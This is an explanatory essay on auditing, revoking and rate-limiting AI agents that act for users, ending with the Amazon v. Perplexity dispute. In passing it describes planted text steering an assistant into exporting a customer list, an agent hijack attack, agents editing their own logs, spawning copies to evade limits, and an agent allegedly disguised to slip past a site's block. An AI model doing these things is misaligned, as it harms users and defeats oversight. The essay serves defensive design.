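1. The assistant creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. When it asks for a token, it also sends the public key and a short message signed with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
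4. For each call to the database, the assistant signs a new message containing the time, the type and address of the request, and a fingerprint of the token.
5. The database verifies the signature, checks that the key matches the fingerprint in the token, and rejects the request if the message is old or describes a different call.

A thief with only the token can't complete step 4. The failed attempt may also leave a log entry suggesting that somebody has a copy of the token. Kühlewind and Birkholz build this requirement into their design, in which an agent's identity credential is "never a bearer token" and depends on a key that the agent generates and keeps.

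Binding a token to a key shows that the caller could use the key, but the caller isn't always the agent named in `act`. An intruder who controls the assistant's computer can make it sign requests. If a vendor gives a thousand agents the same key, a valid signature shows only that one of them, or something else with the key, made the call. In the on-behalf-of-user draft by Senarath and Dissanayaka, the application sends the requests, so binding the token to the application's key would prove that the application made the call, even though `act` names the agent.

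The signed message in DPoP also leaves out the request body. If the export call lists the requested fields in its body, the signature is evidence that the key's holder called the export function, but not that the holder asked for phone numbers.

A service can also bind an impersonation token to a key. Suppose Alice's assistant has a token that contains only her name and is tied to a key no other program uses. If the database logs the key's fingerprint, an investigator could see that the same program sent the 02:00 export and 3,000 earlier postcode corrections, and that Alice's ordinary sales software uses a different key. The fingerprint would then distinguish the assistant's requests from Alice's, even though the log doesn't name the assistant.

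### Gateways that lose the agent's name

All of this can work correctly and still leave no trace at the service that holds the data. Suppose the customer database is an older system behind one of the gateways that South recommends, which swap the agent's detailed token for a plain API key. The export then produces two records:

```
Gateway    02:00:13  POST /export      sub=alice-4471  act=tidy-agent-12
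Database   02:00:14  export customers  user=gateway-service
```

The database's record now tells the company less than it would under impersonation, because it doesn't even include Alice's name. The company can recover both names if it has the gateway's log and can match the entry there to the one in the database's log. Timestamps are probably enough to match a single export at two in the morning, but on a busy afternoon, 40 people's agents may be calling the database through the same key, and matching by time becomes guesswork.

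A shared request number would solve the matching problem. The gateway would generate it, log it and send it on with the call. An old database may have no field for the number, but some let a client include it in a comment on the query. That comment can appear in the query log.

The company also has to make sure only the gateway can use the key. If Carol has a copy in a script from three years ago, her script's exports will appear under `gateway-service` too. An investigator who finds no line for such an export in the gateway's log would at least know to look for another user of the key, provided the log is complete.

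South's argument therefore holds at the gateway, which receives the detailed credential. It holds for the service behind the gateway only if that service also receives the names, or a number that can be used to look them up.

### Can the agent's own records fill the gap?

A good reply to these objections to impersonation is that the program running the assistant can record more than any database log will. It can record Alice's instruction, every customer record the model read, every call the model made and every response. If the company can find the export in the record of the assistant's session, it may not matter that the database recorded only Alice.

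The agent's records are usually the best available evidence of whose instruction caused the act. In the case of planted text, they might show the assistant reading a strange note at 01:59 and calling the export function seconds later. A composite token can't show that sequence. Whether the records can make up for impersonation depends on who keeps them, how well they match the service's log, and what happens if they are missing or altered.

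A hosted assistant's vendor normally keeps the assistant's records. The company may have no right to see them, or the vendor may delete them after 30 days. A vendor whose product leaked a customer list also has some reason to hand them over slowly. A coding agent on Carol's laptop may keep its records in her own files, which the agent can often edit because it runs under her account. If the database and the agent belong to different companies, the database's owner may not know that an agent was involved, and so may not know whom to ask for the records.

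Matching the two logs is simple when one agent makes one export, but much harder when Alice has three assistants running under her name and the two systems' clocks differ by a few seconds. Both logs need a shared identifier, such as a request number or the token's serial number. A browser agent on an ordinary website often has neither, so an investigator has to compare the times of clicks.

Missing records are the most serious difficulty. A matching entry in the agent's log is good evidence that the agent made the export, but the absence of one doesn't show that it didn't. Alice may have exported the list herself, a thief may have used the token elsewhere, or the logging program may have crashed. The following comparison assumes that the agent's log is complete and honest, that agents can't use Alice's own session, and that the thief has the assistant's token but not its key:

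| What happened | Agent's log | Database log under impersonation | Database log with a composite token tied to the agent's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice exported the list | no export | Alice | Alice |
| The assistant made a backup | export, after planning to delete duplicates | Alice | Alice and the agent |
| The assistant obeyed planted text | export, after reading the text | Alice | Alice and the agent |
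| A thief used the assistant's token | no export | Alice | no successful export |

With impersonation, an auditor can't tell Alice from the thief, even if the agent's log is perfect. The composite token alone doesn't show whether the assistant made the backup for its own reasons or because of the planted text. Distinguishing all four cases requires both the agent's log and the bound composite token. Even then, the auditor can only infer the planted text's role from the order of events, because the assistant could have read the text, ignored it and made the backup anyway.

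If somebody might have altered the agent's log, the company needs a second source to check it against. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent that records itself "can produce useful telemetry" but can't by itself provide a third party with non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that the party it concerns can't credibly deny it. The database's log is a useful check because the assistant doesn't write it, but under impersonation that log doesn't mention the assistant. A company that keeps both logs itself, and sends the agent's entries to separate storage as they occur, can probably accept impersonation for low-risk work. I would not accept it for work where the agent's vendor, the company and the database's owner might dispute what happened.

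### The IETF's AUDIT proposal

Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT designed their architecture to link these separate records. The user's side, the agent and the service each record their own part, and all of the records share a trace identifier. For Alice's job, the main records would be:

- An interaction record contains her request to merge duplicates and fix postcodes.
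- An authorization transition record contains the assistant's permissions before and after she approved its access. Later records of this kind cover changes and expiry, so an auditor can reconstruct which permissions were in force at 02:00.
- A delegation record identifies any sub-agent that the assistant started, with the sub-agent's permissions and deadline.
- An action record contains the export, with the assistant as actor and Alice as the person it acted for. It also points back to the interaction record.

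An auditor could start from the export, follow the reference to Alice's request and see that she never asked for an export. The draft gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. Without linked records, she can't tell which of the three made the mistake, or where to ask for a refund.

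The architecture can protect the records from later changes by registering them in a transparency log, which only allows additions. The log returns a receipt for each entry, and an altered record will no longer match its receipt. This protects a record only from the moment of registration. A false record gets a valid receipt too, so the design also calls for an auditing service independent of the agent and a separate record made by the service that carried out the action.

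The design puts privacy at risk, since the records can contain Alice's prompts and the customer data that the assistant read. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering only a hash of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere. They acknowledge that the architecture doesn't solve three problems: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the operators, and a misaligned model.

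The September version defines a human user as the `sub` of any token issued for the job, but its sample token has `agent-42` in `sub` and the user only in a list of delegations. A service that followed the definition and one that followed the sample would write different names in the same log column. This is easy to correct because the field names are placeholders.

In reply to the group's proposed charter, Kieran Sweeney, who is building a delegation product called Cred, pointed out that shopping agents have to use many retail sites where the only credential is a session cookie. Sweeney wanted a form of evidence tied to the action itself, whether or not the site uses OAuth, and guidance on chains in which one step depends on a cookie or API key. Impersonation is hardest to avoid where agents rely on cookies or API keys, so an audit system that works only with OAuth would miss many of the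 cases that most need auditing.

The proposal has moved slowly through the IETF. On 22 May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a meeting to form a working group, with support from Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft and an expected attendance of about 100. Kühlewind argued that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what happened, but have no common way to establish who started an action, under which authority, and how the permissions changed along the way. The IETF marked the request "Declined" on 6 July, and the public history gives no reason.

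Kühlewind and Birkholz revised the architecture in September, and AUDIT got a session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November. Flanagan lists it among the meetings there on identifying agents. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether enough people want to work on a problem and agree on what it is. The session was scheduled for 90 minutes, with no presentations of drafts proposing solutions. Kühlewind had ten minutes for the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Three speakers then had five minutes each for use cases involving end users, companies setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The longest part was a 30-minute open discussion of the scope and charter, followed by questions to the room.

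The IETF doesn't appear to have published minutes or the answers to those questions by early December 2026. Favourable answers would not have created a working group by themselves, since the IETF's leadership has to approve a charter first. The architecture is still an individual draft and expires on 11 March 2027 unless renewed.

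## Stopping or slowing the agent without stopping the user

Investigating the 02:00 export could take days, but the company may want to stop the assistant within minutes. Suppose an alert wakes Omar, an administrator, who logs in at 02:05. He doesn't know what happened yet, but he wants to cut off the assistant without locking Alice out of the customer database when she starts work. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on users' rights to act through AI agents, argues that a user should be able to end an agent's authority and keep her account.

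### What the company can withdraw

Omar has five things to choose from:

- Alice's browser session. Ending it logs out every program that uses its cookie.
- An access token. Revoking one may leave the assistant free to get another.
- A refresh token. Without it, the assistant has to stop when its current access token expires.
- A grant, which is the authorization server's record that Alice approved this application's access. The application's tokens derive from it.
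- The agent's registration, which covers all its users. Disabling `tidy-assistant` stops it for Alice, Bob and everybody else.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardized how an application asks an authorization server to cancel a token. Servers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens and should be able to cancel access tokens. When an application asks to cancel a refresh token, a server that can cancel access tokens should also cancel all those from the same grant. Resend's *Revoke Token* describes how one email service handles cancellation. Revoking an application's refresh token ends the whole grant, and applications cannot cancel a single access token.

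The application that holds the token sends the standard request, usually because the user has logged out or uninstalled it. An assistant under an attacker's control has no reason to send one. Omar would instead use the authorization server's administration page, which Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for but don't specify.

### Cutting off the assistant at 02:05

Omar's options depend on the assistant's credential. Suppose any access token involved was issued at 01:30 and expires at 02:30, as in the earlier example, and the database checks tokens without contacting the authorization server.

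If the assistant works in Alice's browser, it uses her session cookie, and Omar can only end the session for both of them. Websites usually look up the session on every request, so the assistant stops at once, and so does a thief with a copy of the cookie. Alice has to log in again in the morning. If the assistant knows her password, it can log in again too, so Omar also has to reset the password. Quitting the assistant on Alice's computer would keep her logged in, but Omar would need access to the computer, and a thief could still use the copied cookie.

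If the assistant borrowed a token from Alice's sales dashboard, revoking the dashboard's grant also cuts off her access to the dashboard. Similarly, revoking a shared API key stops every agent that uses it. *AI Identity* cites a finding that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys.

If the assistant obtained its own token through the ordinary seven-step flow, Alice's approval created a separate grant. Omar finds `tidy-assistant` in the list of applications she has approved and revokes that grant. Her browser session and sales software don't depend on it, so they keep working. Omar can do this even if the assistant's token identifies only Alice, because the authorization server records which application received the token. Revoking only the assistant's access at the authorization server therefore requires a separate grant, but not an `act` claim. However, the database still accepts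 the assistant's current access token until 02:30.

With a composite token, the database's owner can also stop the assistant by refusing requests with `tidy-agent-12` in `act`, either those made for Alice or those made for anyone, starting with the next request. The owner doesn't need help from the authorization server, which is useful if another company runs that server and is slow to respond at night. With a token that identifies only Alice, the owner could block `alice-4471`, which would lock her out, or block the token's serial number, which would work only until the assistant got a new token. A `client_id` that only this assistant uses would work just as well as `act`.

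| Assistant's credential | What the company does at 02:05 | Effect on Alice | When the assistant loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's session cookie | ends the session | has to log in again | 02:05, unless it can log in again |
| The dashboard's token | revokes the dashboard's grant | loses the dashboard | 02:30 |
| Its own token, identifying only Alice | revokes the assistant's grant | none | 02:30 |
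| Its own composite token | revokes the grant and blocks the agent at the database | none | 02:05 |

Cutting off only the assistant isn't always enough, because if a thief has Alice's password, or if she exported the list herself, the culprit still has access. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a command for such emergencies. A security tool could tell an authorization server to cancel all of a user's tokens and make her log in again before it issues new ones. Since Omar doesn't know the cause yet, he might reasonably use such a command and apologize to Alice later for the interruption.

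He might also want to stop the assistant for everyone. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable a single agent or a blueprint, the template a company uses to create agents of one kind. In another example, Microsoft describes a company with separate sales agents for North America, South America and other markets. Because these agents share a blueprint, an administrator can disable them all or withdraw a permission from all of them in one step.

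Stopping one agent for one user takes more care. When an agent acts for a user, Microsoft's token identifies both, but the access policies for this case apply to users and groups, not to agent identities. Microsoft has a policy template that stops people from using agents and stops agents from acting for them. Omar could presumably apply it only to Alice, but she would then lose her other agents too. These policies also don't affect an agent that reaches a service with an API key. Microsoft warns that if a company blocks agent identities, its teams may build agents under generic application identities, which are harder to recognize.

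### Tokens that outlive the grant

Revoking the assistant's grant may not invalidate tokens that other programs obtained using the assistant's token. Suppose the assistant started a sub-agent at 01:55 to search for duplicates, and the sub-agent exchanged the assistant's token for one of its own, valid until 02:55. At 02:05 Omar revokes the assistant's grant, and the database blocks `tidy-agent-12`. The sub-agent can keep working for 50 minutes, until its own token expires.

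The token exchange standard permits this. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange is a one-time event that "does not create a tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. Each deployment decides whether its authorization server cancels the new token along with the old one. The database's block also fails to stop the sub-agent, because the sub-agent is now the current actor in `act` and the assistant appears only as an earlier one. The database would need a rule that also covers earlier actors.

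The missing link also means that an exchange normally leaves the old token valid, so an assistant that trades a broad token for a narrow one usually still has the broad one. Jones and colleagues expect that an exchange typically won't produce a refresh token, but they allow one when the program needs access after the original credential has stopped working, for example while the user is offline. An overnight assistant could well need that exception, and Omar may need to stop such an agent while Alice is asleep.

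How quickly a service detects a revocation also depends on the token's format. If the token is a random string, the service has to check it with the authorization server, a step called introspection, so it can detect a revocation on the next request. The service may never make that check for a self-contained token. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that revoking self-contained tokens immediately required extra communication between the service and the authorization server, for which there was no standard yet.

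Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, provide one form of it:

1. When the authorization server issues a token, it assigns the token a position in a long list of bits and writes that position into the token.
2. To revoke the token, the server changes the bit at that position.
3. The server publishes the list, compressed and signed.
4. The service downloads the list from time to time and looks up each token it receives.

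One list can cover millions of tokens, so the service contacts the server far less often than with introspection. The server also doesn't learn which tokens the service is checking. But a service that downloads the list every ten minutes can accept a revoked token for almost that long. In November 2026 the specification was with the IETF's editors, the last stage before publication as a standard.

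A status list doesn't restore the link between exchanged tokens. To stop the sub-agent along with the assistant, the authorization server has to change the bits for both tokens, so it needs a record that the sub-agent's token came from the assistant's. It can keep that record if it handled the exchange. If another company's server issued the sub-agent's token, the first server has no bit for that token.

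Under McGuinness's Actor Profile draft, when a user revokes her delegation to an agent, access tokens already issued to agents further down the chain remain valid until they expire. Cancelling a single token doesn't cancel the delegation behind it. Once the authorization server has a record of the revocation, it should refuse to issue new tokens for that combination of user and agent, and it must not skip this check because the chain is long. The draft doesn't standardize what happens to refresh tokens, and it acknowledges that long-lived ones can delay the effect of a revocation.

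A service that uses introspection to check whether a token is still valid can reject a revoked token before it expires. McGuinness's draft recommends introspection at sensitive services, but it also calls a token's lifetime "the primary control" on the grounds that revocation can't affect tokens already issued, which is true only if the service never checks.

South considers revocation down a chain of agents largely unsolved, particularly where an agent can narrow a token and pass it on without contacting any server. South suggests that login systems could announce revocations through shared standards, including a command called "Unauthorize". But as South describes it, that command ends a user account's session at a service, so it would log Alice out too unless the agent has its own session or account.

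### How long an agent can keep going

If the service doesn't check for revocation, the assistant can keep using its token after the company revokes the grant, until the token expires. This exposure lasts at most L, the token's lifetime, and averages L/2 if the assistant always has a token and the revocation comes at a random moment. Multiplying the remaining time by the assistant's call rate gives the number of calls it can still make.

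Suppose the assistant makes ten calls a second. With a one-minute token, it can make up to 600 more calls after revocation, and 300 on average. With a one-hour token, it can make up to 36,000, and 18,000 on average. The 25 minutes left on the token at 02:05 would allow 15,000 calls. Even a one-minute token may last too long if the harm takes only one call, as the export did.

A chain of agents can prolong access after the user revokes it. Suppose each agent exchanges its token just before it expires, and the authorization server checks only the incoming token's signature and expiry time. Three one-hour tokens in succession could keep part of the job running for nearly three hours after Omar revoked the grant. If the server also checked whether the grant still existed, it would refuse to issue the second token.

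Very short token lifetimes have drawbacks. An eight-hour job needs 480 one-minute tokens instead of eight one-hour tokens, and the job stops if the authorization server is down for even a couple of minutes. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its products less reliable without eliminating the risk. Its tokens normally last an hour, but they can now last up to 28 hours if the application and the service both support live checks. The login system then notifies the service of important events, usually almost immediately but sometimes up to 15 minutes later.

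| Arrangement | Longest exposure | Calls at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute token, no check | 1 minute | 600 |
| One-hour token, no check | 1 hour | 36,000 |
| 28-hour token, service notified of the revocation | 15 minutes | 9,000 |
| 28-hour token, service not notified | 28 hours | 1,008,000 |

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes help only if applications support the checks. For agents, the benefit also depends on which events trigger a notification. Microsoft lists five: someone disables or deletes the user's account, the user's password changes, someone turns on multifactor authentication for the account, an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens, or the system decides that the user is at high risk. All five concern the user, so Omar could use one of them to stop the assistant within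 minutes, but he would interrupt Alice too. A change to an access policy can take up to a day to take effect, and if the company can't wait, Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions.

Time is also a poor measure of when an agent's work is finished. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token can remain valid after the task is complete. If the assistant had merged its last duplicate at 01:50, it would have had no legitimate reason to use the database at 02:00, but its token would still have worked. The company could have the assistant's platform revoke the grant automatically when the job ends, without asking Alice for more approvals.

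South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows instead of how long it lasts. An agent whose credential allows 300 merges can make at most 300, however long a revocation takes to arrive. The database has to keep the count, and the limit has to apply to particular operations, because an allowance of 300 calls of any kind would still permit the export.

### Jobs the service has already accepted

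Revocation can also come too late for work the assistant has already handed over. Suppose that at 02:04 the assistant asked the database to email a weekly copy of the customer list to an outside address, starting at 03:00. The database checked the assistant's token and queued the job. At 03:00 it runs the job itself, without checking the token again.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sets out a method for cancelling an agent's authority. Revocation first stops new authority from being issued. Each service then installs a "fence", a check that blocks actions relying on the cancelled authority at the point where they would take effect. The service must also account for jobs it accepted before the fence was in place. There are three possible outcomes: the cancelled authority can cause no further actions, it still can, or nobody can tell. If a service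 provides no evidence, the outcome remains unknown however long the administrator waits.

They tested this on a small system that used no real outside services. In the three runs that only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority, an action scheduled earlier still went through. In the two runs that added a fence, the system rejected the action. The tests can't show how many commercial services would install such a fence.

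Naming the agent could matter most for revocation with the queued export. A job labelled only `alice-4471` looks like one of Alice's own scheduled reports, so Omar has to cancel all her pending jobs, leave them all, or inspect them one by one. If the database saved the agent's name or the grant's identifier with each job, he could cancel only the assistant's jobs.

A system can also stop too much when several users share an agent. If Bob has separately authorized the sub-agent that searches for duplicates, removing it would stop his work as well as Alice's. Zhu and Wang would let the sub-agent continue under Bob's authority, but only after the system explicitly transfers the work to him, so that Alice's cancelled permissions can't carry over. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar rule in a system called VERA, where a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorization remains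 valid.

Revoking an agent's authority does not retrieve data the agent has already copied. *Delegation Rights* therefore argues that revocation should also trigger any duties to delete the user's data.

### Whose requests count?

Sometimes the company only needs to slow the agent down. A rate limit caps how many requests a service accepts from one party in a given period, and the service has to decide what counts as one party. Suppose the database receives these calls in an hour (all numbers invented):

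| Source | Calls |
|---|---|
| Alice, by hand | 200 |
| The assistant, for Alice | 6,000 |
| Bob, by hand | 100 |
| The assistant, for Bob | 300 |

With a limit of 1,000 calls an hour, the result depends on how the database counts:

| What the limit applies to | Count above 1,000 | Who is slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Each user | Alice: 6,200 | Alice and the assistant working for her |
| Each agent | the assistant: 6,300 | the assistant, for both Alice and Bob |
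| Each pair of user and agent | Alice and the assistant: 6,000 | only the assistant working for Alice |

Counting requests by user slows Alice's own work when her assistant sends too many. Counting by agent avoids this but slows Bob's assistant because of a job he has nothing to do with. Counting by each pair of user and agent is fairest here. If the assistant uses Alice's session, the database can count only by user. If the assistant has its own token, the database can also count by `client_id`, even without an `act` claim.

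A service that can tell an application from its user may still count their requests together. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* gives each user 5,000 requests an hour, shared among her personal access tokens and the applications acting for her. An agent making ten requests a second for Carol would use them all in 8 minutes and 20 seconds, and her own scripts would then fail until the hour was over. Some business applications get 15,000 requests an hour, but their requests count toward the same total. In GitHub's example, such an application makes 10,000 requests and has 5,000 left, while the user's personal tokens have none.

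GitHub also limits how much new content a user can create, generally to 500 items an hour, and counts actions on its website toward that limit. So an agent filing hundreds of bug reports in Carol's name could presumably stop her from filing one in her browser.

An application that acts as itself at GitHub has a separate allowance of at least 5,000 requests an hour. Outside GitHub's largest business plan, that can rise to 12,500 as the number of users and repositories grows. GitHub suggests that organizations consider this arrangement instead of personal tokens for automated work. An agent at GitHub therefore does better on rate limits with its own account than with delegated access.

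Google gives each application project a separate Gmail limit of 6,000 "quota units" a minute for each user. Reading a message uses 20 units and sending one uses 100, so an assistant can read 300 of Alice's messages a minute or send 60. Reaching this limit doesn't affect her other email programs if they belong to different projects. Each project also has a total limit of 1,200,000 units a minute, which 200 users' assistants would reach at full speed. Once a project reaches that total, the vendor's busiest customers could slow down the rest.

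None of these limits on calls would have stopped the export, which took one call. A limit on the amount of data might have. Google has announced a daily limit for Google Drive of one tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes) of outgoing data per project, but doesn't enforce it yet. A customer list of ordinary size would be far below that limit.

### Machine-speed traffic under a person's name

Fraud detection often compares a user's activity with her usual behaviour. Suppose Alice normally opens about 40 customer records a day, during office hours, from one city, and her assistant then opens 6,000 in one night from a data centre. If the requests identify only Alice, whoever monitors her account has good reason to suspect a thief and lock her out. In Microsoft's system, a high risk rating for a user is one of the five events that can cut off her access within minutes.

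The opposite mistake may be worse. After a month of such nights, the system may come to treat opening thousands of records at 02:00 as normal for Alice, so a thief who does the same with her account will not stand out. Separate names let a service learn one pattern for Alice and another for her assistant. Microsoft already monitors agent identities for sudden increases in sign-ins, failed access attempts and use of unfamiliar resources, and an administrator can respond by disabling the agent. An agent's pattern may still be hard to learn because its work can change completely with each new instruction.

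### Many names for one agent

A limit on each agent works only if agents can't easily get new names. Suppose Alice's job needs 100,000 calls and the database allows each agent 1,000 an hour. Her assistant could start 100 copies of itself, each with its own name, and finish within the hour. Limiting each pair of user and agent doesn't help, because Alice forms a new pair with each copy. *AI Identity* notes that the same model can run as many instances at once, and that nobody can enforce one name per instance without tying the name to particular hardware. Where clients can register anonymously, an attacker can create the names without a vendor's help.

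Even without any attack, an assistant that starts a helper for each customer record could exceed the database's capacity while every agent stays within its own limit.

The service can respond by adding a limit on something harder to multiply, which in a company is usually the employee. The database could allow 1,000 calls an hour for each pair, 3,000 for all of Alice's agents together and another 1,000 for Alice herself. Her 100 copies would then share 3,000 calls, and she could still work by hand. This requires tokens that reliably separate agents from people, since an agent that borrows her session could also use up her personal allowance. On a public website where anyone can open an account, people can easily create more user names too, so the service may have to count calls by vendor, payment card or network address.

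Charging for heavy use makes extra traffic expensive, whether it is sent in the user's name or the agent's. In May 2026, after launching tools for agents, Google began changing the quotas for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, citing abuse of its interfaces and unintended large-scale transfers of data. It plans to charge projects that exceed a daily threshold, so splitting an assistant into 100 agents within the same project wouldn't lower the bill. Google expects fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard allowance. Gmail's threshold is 80 million units a day, which ten users' assistants would exceed if they ran at full speed around the clock.

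## Must an agent reveal itself to the service?

Alice's company owns the customer database and employs Alice, so she and the company both have reason to want a log that distinguishes her from her assistant. A shop and its customers may not share that interest. Suppose Alice, at home, asks an agent to buy a kettle from an online shop where she has an account. The shop may want to know about the agent in order to turn it away, so Alice may prefer that the shop not notice it.

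A US appeals court considered a dispute of this kind in 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon in the user's account. Amazon sued, complaining that the agent didn't identify itself. The court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), describes both companies' arguments.

### The agent as the user's tool

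When Alice buys the kettle herself, her browser requests each page from the shop and may fill in her address and card number at checkout. Nobody expects the browser to identify itself as a separate shopper. Perplexity compared Comet's agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in such a form, and argued that any intent behind a purchase belongs to the user because the software has none of its own. On this view, the shop is dealing with one principal, Alice, so there is no second party to reveal.

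Alice also has a right to everything the agent reaches. The shop already lets her search for kettles, read her order history and pay with her saved card, so an agent that does these things in her account gets nothing the shop has refused her. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Journalists and researchers depend on this principle too. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported a brief in the case, points out that they study online platforms with tools that often work through volunteers' accounts. A platform that could veto these tools could use that power to block research about itself.

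The comparison with a browser is imperfect because an agent may choose which kettle to buy, while Safari only enters the address that Alice saved. Amazon stressed this autonomy and cited Perplexity's own description of the agent as behaving like "an efficient human shopper". Text planted on a product page could also lead the agent to buy something Alice never asked for, and it would be odd to say she intended that purchase.

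The user doesn't entirely control Comet's agent either. It sends screenshots from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The tool argument is most convincing for software that runs on Alice's own computer and does what she could have predicted. It becomes less convincing as the vendor's model makes more of the decisions.

### What a shop can do to an agent it recognizes

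Even if the agent is more than a tool, Alice has a practical reason not to disclose it. A shop that recognizes an agent can block it, charge Alice more, or steer her toward the shop's own agent.

There is good evidence that a program that identifies itself can be blocked. Browsers normally send a user-agent string, a short text describing the software, with each request, so a program that names itself honestly is easy to block. Smith notes that a string announcing Comet's agent would allow Amazon to block it. Amazon was already blocking other programs. In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, after earlier steps against crawlers tied to Meta, Google and Perplexity.

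Amazon also has its own AI products to promote. In May 2026 it began showing answers from its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that the dispute with Perplexity might really be about the tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue Amazon could lose because agents don't look at ads. Perplexity made a similar accusation in court.

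Amazon could have a valid security concern as well as a commercial motive. But the possible commercial motive gives users reason to doubt that a shop would use an agent's disclosure only for security. A shop could plausibly also charge higher prices to people who use agents, although the evidence in this dispute concerns blocking.

### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

Flanagan raises a privacy concern that applies even if the shop has no competing agent. Once Alice logs in, the shop knows who she is, even if her agent is concealed. But her dealings through an agent may also reveal her goals, her constraints and which decisions she is willing to delegate. Flanagan contrasts visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without her employer finding out. Even the presence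 of an agent can reveal something about the user, since some people use one to navigate websites because of a disability.

Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities. Suppose Alice's agent uses the identifier `home-agent-77` with the shop, a pharmacy and a job site. If the three compare records, or sell them to the same data broker, the identifier reveals that one agent bought a kettle, renewed a prescription and sent a job application. The shop has Alice's name and address, so anyone with the combined records can link all three activities to her. According to Flanagan, identifying software as an agent needn't identify its user, but the information that services exchange to establish trust in the agent could.

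This conflicts with what auditors want, because the permanent agent identifiers and shared trace identifiers that help an investigator link records would also help a data broker link them.

Hiding the agent from the shop also doesn't hide Alice's activities from the agent's vendor, which may see more of her life than any single shop does. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. Amazon isn't neutral, but the concern applies to any agent whose model runs on its vendor's servers.

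### The service's reasons for wanting to know

Amazon's main argument was about security. Its letter accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage risk. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint cited reports of CometJacking, an attack that hijacks the agent to steal data. Another report described Comet following a link in an obvious phishing email and then asking its user for her bank login. A shop that recognized an agent with such a flaw could require the customer to confirm each purchase until the vendor fixed it.

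Smith found Amazon's evidence limited. Only one of the cyber risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity also said it had fixed any such problems. Still, the general argument doesn't depend on Comet's flaws.

Rate limits and fraud detection also work better when the shop can tell Alice's clicks from her agent's requests. For most of these purposes, the shop needs to know only that software is acting, not its name.

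A service may also have contract terms to enforce. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes Amazon's Conditions of Use, which prohibit robots and similar data-gathering tools, as well as any use of account information for a third party's benefit. It is debatable whether a shopping agent is a data-gathering tool. But Amazon can't apply a rule about agents if it can't recognize them, so a customer who hides her agent is in effect deciding for herself that the rule doesn't bind her.

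Amazon also claims a more general right to set conditions. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says have the same duty to operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). That comparison fits an earlier Perplexity product, "Buy with Pro", better than it fits Comet. According to the complaint, as Retail Insight Network summarizes it, Buy with Pro placed orders in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity stood between Amazon and the customer, much as a travel agency does between an airline and its passengers. With Comet, the customer orders through her own account, and Amazon deals with her directly.

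### Amazon v. Perplexity

In late 2024, Perplexity reportedly agreed to stop using its agents on Amazon. Before the Comet browser's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use the store. Amazon says that it first detected Comet's agent there in August 2025, and that Perplexity then released new versions of the browser to avoid detection.

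On 4 November 2025, four days after the letter, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The complaint alleged that Perplexity had purposely configured Comet not to identify its agent. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) summarized the accusation as disguising the agent as a human user. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025) quotes Amazon's demands that Perplexity be transparent about the agent and respect Amazon's right to limit what it does in customers' accounts. Amazon could enforce those limits much more easily if the agent identified itself. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threat "bullying".

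Amazon at first identified and blocked the agent. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the agent's user-agent string, which identifies the software to a website. If it did, that is harder to defend than failing to announce the agent. The argument that an agent is like a browser may excuse silence, but it doesn't justify changing the string to get past a block.

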